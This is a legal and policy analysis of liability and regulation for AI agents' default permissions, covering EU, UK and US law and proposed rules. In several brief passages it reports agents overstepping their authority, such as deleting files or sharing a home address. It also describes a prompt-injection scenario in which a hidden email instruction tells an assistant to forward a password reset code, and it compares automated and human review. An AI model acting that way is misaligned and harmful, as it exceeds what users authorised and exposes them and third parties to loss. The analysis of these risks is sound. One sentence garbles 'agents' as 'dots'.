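A vendor may argue that the user could have chosen a stricter setting, and American courts sometimes accept a similar argument about optional safety equipment. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court ruled for a manufacturer that had offered a reversing alarm as an option, which a school bus company chose not to buy. The court asked whether the buyer knew the product and the option well, whether the product was reasonably safe without it in normal use, and whether the buyer could weigh the risks. A company administrator who selects auto mode may be such a buyer, but a consumer who has never opened the permissions menu is not.

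Warnings are a weaker defense, at least in Europe. According to the EU directive's notes, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. They can still influence what the public expects of an agent, and a user who ignores a specific warning may share the fault. A general statement that AI can make mistakes would hardly help the vendor, because users would not learn from it which folder is at risk or how to protect it.

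Misuse is a strong defense when someone is warned to use bypass mode only in isolated environments but uses it on a computer full of irreplaceable files. The defense would be weaker if a user had approved prompts out of habit. The directive treats misuse as foreseeable if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the EU's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. Anthropic's own data show that users approve nearly every prompt, so the company could hardly call the habit unforeseeable, and even bypass mode is commonly used.

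The vendor's best evidence may be that its automated reviewer stops more dangerous commands than people do. Under the *Restatement*, an alternative design does not help the claimant if it would create other dangers at least as great as the one it removes. Anthropic could argue that manual approval would create such dangers, because it tires users and leads them to use bypass mode. On the available evidence, this would be a good answer to a claim that auto mode is defective because it does not ask the user for approval.

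It would not answer a claim that Anthropic should also have turned on Claude Code's sandbox, because the two can run together. Anthropic would have to show that a default sandbox would break too many ordinary tasks or fail too often on some computers. In the EU, it could add that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so Codex's default sandbox would not be enough to prove the case.

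### Would agency law fit better?

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, as an estate agent does when selling a house for its owner. Some lawyers think it suits AI agents better than product law because it deals directly with authority. When an agent deletes files after a request to "clean up," the dispute is about what the user authorized, and courts have long applied agency law to vague instructions. A human agent must act with care and loyalty and stay within the authority the principal has given. The principal is bound by what the agent does within that authority, or within the authority the principal appears to have given.

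Agency law could also fill some gaps in product law. Agency law has no general rule against claims for purely financial loss, so it could apply to an unwanted purchase. It could let third parties bring a claim against the user who sent the agent, without having to prove a technical defect.

The main objection is that software cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program has no money and cannot owe a duty, so the principal has nobody to sue for disloyalty or carelessness. If courts adopted only the part of agency law that binds the principal, users would be responsible for the agent's actions but have no claim of their own, which could leave them worse off than product law does.

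A court could avoid this by treating the vendor as the user's agent and the software as the vendor's tool. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case over software that screens job applicants, is a partial precedent. In 2024, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday, the software's vendor, had acted as an agent of the employers that used its product, because they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. The ruling came at an early stage and concerned employment law, so it does not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic owes its users a duty of loyalty. Neither company has accepted such a duty in its terms.

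Lawmakers could also fill the gaps directly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over careless conduct, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents involving agents have since renewed the debate. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October even the centrist parties allied with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about whether to bring such rules back.

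Product law seems to fit default permissions better than agency law does. The vendor chooses a default for everyone before any user gives an instruction, so there is no individual grant of authority to interpret. Agency law is more useful once a user has set a task and the parties disagree about what it included. Some cases raise both issues, such as that of Matt Robb, whose agent gave a buyer his home address. The agency question is whether permission to answer messages included arranging a visit, and the product question is whether Meta should have designed one setting to cover both.

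## Should narrow defaults be required by law?

There is a good case for a law that limits what a consumer agent can access at the start, and a weaker one for a law that requires more approval prompts. EU and UK law already require protective defaults in general terms, but neither specifies which permissions an agent may start with. The three main bills on advanced AI in the US Congress appear not to regulate consumer permissions, but a less prominent bill, the AI AGENT Act, would regulate some of them.

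### Laws that already cover defaults

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, binds the "controller," the company that decides why and how to use personal data. By default, a controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule limits how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU.

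Regulators enforce Article 25 against default settings. In September 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly for making children's accounts public by default.

A vendor would struggle to justify access that no feature uses, such as the unused operations that Zhu and colleagues found in ChatGPT's connectors. For other access, much depends on how the vendor describes its purpose. An agent has no need to read private letters to find one receipt, but almost every message could be necessary if the purpose is "help with your email." Article 25 does not require approval prompts, sandboxes or backups, and it does not protect files that contain no personal data.

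Article 25 of the GDPR may also offer little protection to people who run an agent themselves. The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, and it encourages but does not require software makers who are not controllers to build in data protection. Someone who runs OpenClaw on their own mail may therefore have no claim against its developers under Article 25, although a company that receives the mail to run the model could still be a controller.

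The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with settings. From 11 December 2027, makers of software and connected devices must supply their products with a "secure by default configuration," limit the ways an attacker could get in, and process only the data the product needs. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless the maker substantially changes the product. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

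The act covers installed coding agents, and phone apps along with the vendor servers those apps depend on. It probably does not cover agents used only through a website. Makers must assess the risks and choose a default that addresses them, but the act does not specify which one. Anthropic could argue that auto mode is secure because it stops most dangerous commands. A regulator could reply that leaving the sandbox off exposes every file the user can open.

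The act's requirement that products protect stored data from changes "not authorised by the user" may apply to more than attacks. It could arguably cover an agent that deletes lecture notes when asked to renumber pages. A breach of the act could also help victims in court, because it could trigger the presumption of a defect under the EU's new product liability rules.

Britain's password rule is much narrower. Since 29 April 2024, makers of internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, have had to give each device its own password or require the user to set one. The rule does not apply to an agent supplied as software. A smart speaker with a built-in agent would have to meet the password requirement, but the agent could still have access to the owner's whole mailbox.

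The password rule is easy to enforce because anyone can check it by comparing two devices. It also protects people who don't own the devices. In 2016, attackers used factory passwords to infect hundreds of thousands of devices with malware called Mirai, then used them to knock major websites offline. A similar ban for agents would be harder to write because permission to delete email, unlike a shared password, has a legitimate use that would justify the risk.

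### What regulators have said about agents

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents that explains how the regulator would apply existing law. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out that the report is not formal guidance. Its chapter on risks, *Data protection and privacy risks*, tells organizations not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future." That possible future use is vendors' reason for requesting broad scopes before they know the task. The ICO also warns against describing a purpose so broadly that it covers everything an agent might do.

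Spain's data protection agency was more specific in February. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses a security principle called the Rule of 2, which developers of the Chromium browser introduced in 2021 and others later adapted for agents. An agent should not combine all three of these without safeguards:

- It processes text that may come from an attacker.
- It can access sensitive information.
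- It acts automatically.

The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email by itself and has unrestricted access to the user's sensitive information, and says nobody should allow this configuration. Since a mailbox contains both private information and messages from strangers, the practical remedy is for a person to supervise the agent's actions. Taken literally, that is stricter than ChatGPT's default, which allows low-risk actions without asking the user first. But the AEPD was advising organizations that process personal data, and it presents the rule as a minimum for security, not a complete test of legality.

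In February, the Dutch regulator warned that autonomous agents with broad system access can create serious security and privacy risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. In March, the UK's competition authority published a research paper on agents and consumers, and guidance for businesses that use agents, TechRound (2026) reports. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that will affect agents, according to its *Next steps*.

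### The case for a mandate

Users struggle to judge the risk of an agent's permissions. Even software developers often only partly understand what their agents do, and the ICO thinks members of the public are unlikely to know how to manage an agent's controls without help. It concludes that suppliers must make their systems suitable before selling them. Users also tend to keep a default, such as permission to read a whole mailbox, when nothing prompts them to reconsider it.

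Giving users better information would not protect outsiders, because a well-informed user can still choose broad access that puts them at risk. The people who wrote the emails in a user's mailbox never consented to an agent reading them, and they cannot avoid the risk by switching to another product.

A lawsuit over a default may take so long that the vendor has abandoned the default before the case ends. In the chatbot case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, nearly two years passed between a boy's death in February 2024 and the settlement. By contrast, Anthropic moved nearly all of Claude Code's users to a new default in less than four months.

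In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out conditions under which safety rules work better than lawsuits. Rules have an advantage if the party that causes the harm could not pay for it or is unlikely to be sued. Lawsuits have an advantage if that party knows much more about the risk than a regulator does, and they can cost less to administer because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong.

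For agents, some of these conditions favor relying on lawsuits and others favor a mandate. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to compensate someone for a lost photo album, and they know more than regulators about how their agents behave. But many victims will never sue, because they do not know that an agent leaked their information or because the loss is too small. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for leaks and small losses than for a failure like the one at PocketOS, where a business knew what had happened and had a lot of money at stake.

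### The case against a mandate

A badly chosen rule could make agents less safe. Suppose that in January 2026 Congress had required a person to approve every file edit and shell command. Claude Code's default at the time would have complied. But the law would have stopped Anthropic from replacing that default with auto mode in August, even though auto mode's automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's test. Prompt fatigue is a much weaker objection to limits on access, because an agent doesn't have to ask permission for things it never needs to do, such as deleting mail.

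Wang and colleagues describe a tradeoff between open defaults, which are convenient but lead to more incidents, and closed ones, which are safer but get in the way. Their example of an open default is Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, and their example of a closed one is Codex. They found no product that balances the two well.

The people the ICO consulted were similarly divided. Some wanted users to choose an agent's access at the start and expand it once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred to give it more information from the beginning, so that it could learn and personalize its work.

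A law could require vendors to generate limits for each task, but the technology may not be ready. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system in which a model writes the safety rules. It produced only about 71% of the rules needed.

Rules can also become outdated quickly. The Cyber Resilience Act was adopted in October 2024, but its rules on defaults do not apply until more than three years later. Such a delay is less of a problem for a broad requirement such as "secure by default" than for one that specifies a pop-up window or a particular scope. But broader wording makes it harder for a vendor to tell in advance whether its default is legal.

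Small and open-source developers may lack the resources to handle the paperwork. The June 2026 discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, even counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers. Someone running OpenClaw on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the access the bill guarantees. The draft lets the FTC accept a self-declaration, which would reduce the burden.

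Lawmakers could exempt unpaid developers, as the Cyber Resilience Act largely does for free software developed outside a business. But OpenClaw has weaker protection than the main commercial products, so the exemption would leave out some of the users who most need a safer default.

### Five kinds of rule

Lawmakers who want safer defaults do not have to choose between a fixed list of permissions and no rule at all.

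| Option | What it requires | Who checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on access | The agent starts with only the access that its enabled features need | A regulator or account provider compares scopes with features | The vendor describes a feature so broadly that it needs everything |
| Approval for irreversible actions only | A person approves actions such as sending, paying and permanent deletion | A regulator tries the agent on test accounts | The agent misclassifies an action, or the user approves without reading |
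| Performance standard for review | Any method of review must stop enough harmful actions and block few harmless ones | An independent laboratory runs tests that vendors have not seen | The tests do not resemble real harm |
| Standard disclosure at set-up | Every vendor explains its default in the same short format | A consumer regulator compares the description with the agent's behavior | Users skip it, and outsiders never see it |
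| Reduced liability | Nothing compulsory, but vendors that meet a standard face fewer claims | A certification body, then the courts | The standard is weak and victims lose their claims |

### The five options applied to a new mailbox connection

Suppose Maria connects an assistant to Gmail to find the receipt for a washing machine. A week later, she asks it to clear out old newsletters. The next day, a stranger sends her an email with a hidden instruction to forward a password reset code to another address.

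**Fixed limits on access.** The vendor would request only read access when Maria connects her Gmail account, which is enough to find the receipt. To clear out the newsletters, the assistant would need a second consent screen. The narrowest Gmail scope that lets an app move messages to the trash also lets it send mail, so when the malicious email arrives, Gmail would allow the assistant to forward the code. The law could prevent this by requiring the extra access to expire after each task, but Maria would then see another consent screen every time she wanted to tidy her mailbox.

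Even so, requiring narrow defaults is the easiest option to check from outside. A regulator can press "connect," read the list of scopes and ask the vendor which feature needs each one.

The law could require approval only for irreversible actions. The assistant could then find the receipt and move newsletters to the trash without asking, because Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days. It would have to ask before permanently deleting anything or forwarding the password reset code. Maria would see few prompts, and she would have a fair chance of noticing one that read, "Send a password reset code to someone you have never written to?"

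Irreversible actions can be hard to identify. If the assistant moves an important message to the trash with the newsletters, Maria can restore it only if she notices within 30 days. An assistant with a browser could leak the code by opening a web address that contains it, which would look like ordinary browsing. The AEPD recommends designing some agent actions to be reversible, which would reduce the number that need approval but would not help with leaks.

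The law could set a **performance standard**, such as requiring review to stop at least 85% of harmful mailbox actions in a test while wrongly blocking no more than 1% of harmless ones. Maria's vendor could use people, a model, fixed rules or a combination to meet it. Based on Anthropic's test with shell commands, the automated reviewer would meet the first requirement and people would fall far short of it. Anthropic did not publish the figure needed to check the second.

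The test would have to be large. With 100 harmful actions, a reviewer that really stops 80% of them would pass by luck about 13% of the time, and one that really stops 90% would fail about 4% of the time. With 1,000 independent actions, both kinds of error would almost disappear.

Who writes the test also matters. OpenAI's Auto-review did much better in OpenAI's own study than in the comparison that Anthropic commissioned. The two studies measured different things, but a vendor would prefer a legal test based on the one OpenAI ran.

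**Standard disclosure.** Before connecting the assistant, Maria might read: "This assistant can search all your email at any time. It can move messages to the trash without asking. It keeps this access until you disconnect it." This notice would tell her more about the agent's default than Google's consent screen does, and would give regulators a clear statement to compare with the agent's behavior, as Michael and Roesner did with existing settings. But it would not stop the assistant from forwarding the code, and Maria's friends would never see it.

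The law could reduce liability for vendors whose agents start with read access and ask before sending anything. Warner's draft bill has a mild version of this, in which certified providers would be presumed to have met the bill's duties unless the FTC showed otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its income from a single vendor, but it could get 45% from each of two.

A stronger version would protect vendors from lawsuits. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which paired a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield was meant for AI that professionals such as doctors use with clients, so it would not have applied to Maria's case.

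Victims gain from such a bargain only if the standard prevents enough harm to outweigh the compensation they lose. Suppose an agent creates $20 of expected harm per user each year and the vendor would normally pay 40% of it, leaving $12 with users and outsiders. If certification reduced the vendor's share to 10%, victims would bear 90% of the remaining harm. They would be better off only if the total fell below about $13.33, so the standard would have to prevent more than a third of the harm.

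For Maria's mailbox, a ban on access that no enabled feature uses has the fewest drawbacks, because she would lose no functionality. Requiring her approval before the agent sends sensitive information or permanently deletes mail would cover some of the remaining risk with few prompts. A performance standard seems better suited to coding agents, which run too many commands for a person to check. Disclosure would be easy to add but would prevent little harm by itself.

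Lawmakers could also combine approaches to liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares assigning blame, relying on the market and giving victims quick relief, and argues that the main task is deciding how to combine them.

### Who supports which rules

Data protection regulators come closest to supporting fixed limits on access. The ICO and AEPD want organizations to justify the data an agent can access, although neither has proposed a list of permitted scopes. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson prefers to apply existing law before Congress adds new laws.

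Consumer groups have asked for stronger rules on AI, but their main demands concern dangers other than default permissions. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and other groups signed a September letter to the US Senate calling for binding government safety standards for advanced AI, independent evaluations and continued state regulation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter does not mention default permissions. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* comes closer, warning that agents get more data and access with less responsibility, but it focuses on the risk that companies could use agents to set individual prices.

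Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to restrict an AI system's permissions to the minimum its task needs. They add that future systems may be able to manipulate people into granting more permissions. If so, a limit users can remove with one click would offer little protection against the most capable agents. Wang and colleagues put more emphasis on designing better ways for people to take part in security decisions, with automated checks handling the routine ones.

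Vendors generally prefer flexibility to required prompts. Microsoft prefers to save human review for riskier or less certain actions, which resembles the second option. Anthropic's case for auto mode would fit a performance standard, since it is based on how many dangerous commands each kind of review stops. Neither position amounts to support for a legal mandate.

Technical standards could make several of the options easier to enforce. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing broad permission scopes with detailed conditions, such as letting an agent add items to a shopping cart only up to a set amount. The account provider would check the condition each time the agent acted. It would also keep a signed record of what the user saw and how they approved it, which could settle some disputes about what the user had authorized.

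Authors at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is an individual draft with no formal standing, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless they update it.

### Bills in the US Congress

The three most prominent AI bills in December 2026 are the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills but doesn't discuss what a consumer agent may do with a user's email or files. A model could pass a test for catastrophic risks and still be used in an assistant that can delete a whole mailbox.

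The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could still affect who pays, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That might help someone whose private message an agent sent to a stranger, but apparently not a user who lost their own photographs. The draft would also place liability on the model's developer, which may not be the company that supplied the agent and chose its default, as was the case at PocketOS.

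Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, deals with consumer agents directly. Its main purpose is to make large online platforms open their services to agents from other companies. In return, agents would have duties to their users. An agent that can use someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards should behave in a "fiduciary-like manner," according to a summary from Warner's office (2026).

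The June draft describes the access a user gives an agent as "scope-limited" and "revocable." Agents could use personal data only as reasonably necessary for the service the user delegated. They could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or cause the user foreseeable harm. The FTC could set the scope of access for agents in particular commercial settings. When calculating a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation.

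Vendors could not use their terms to waive these duties. OpenAI's terms could still ask people to supervise their dots, but that clause would not excuse a dot that acted against its user's reasonable expectations.

However, the draft sets no default. It covers only agents' dealings with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers, so it would not protect files on a laptop. Its rule against foreseeable harm protects only the user, although the duty to safeguard personal data may also help other people whose information the agent accesses.

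The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the introduced version leaves further gaps. It does not cover an agent that controls the user's own browser, so a vendor might avoid the rules by having its agent sign in as the user. It also does not specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

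Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help outsiders bring claims against AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Like the AI LEAD Act, these bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.
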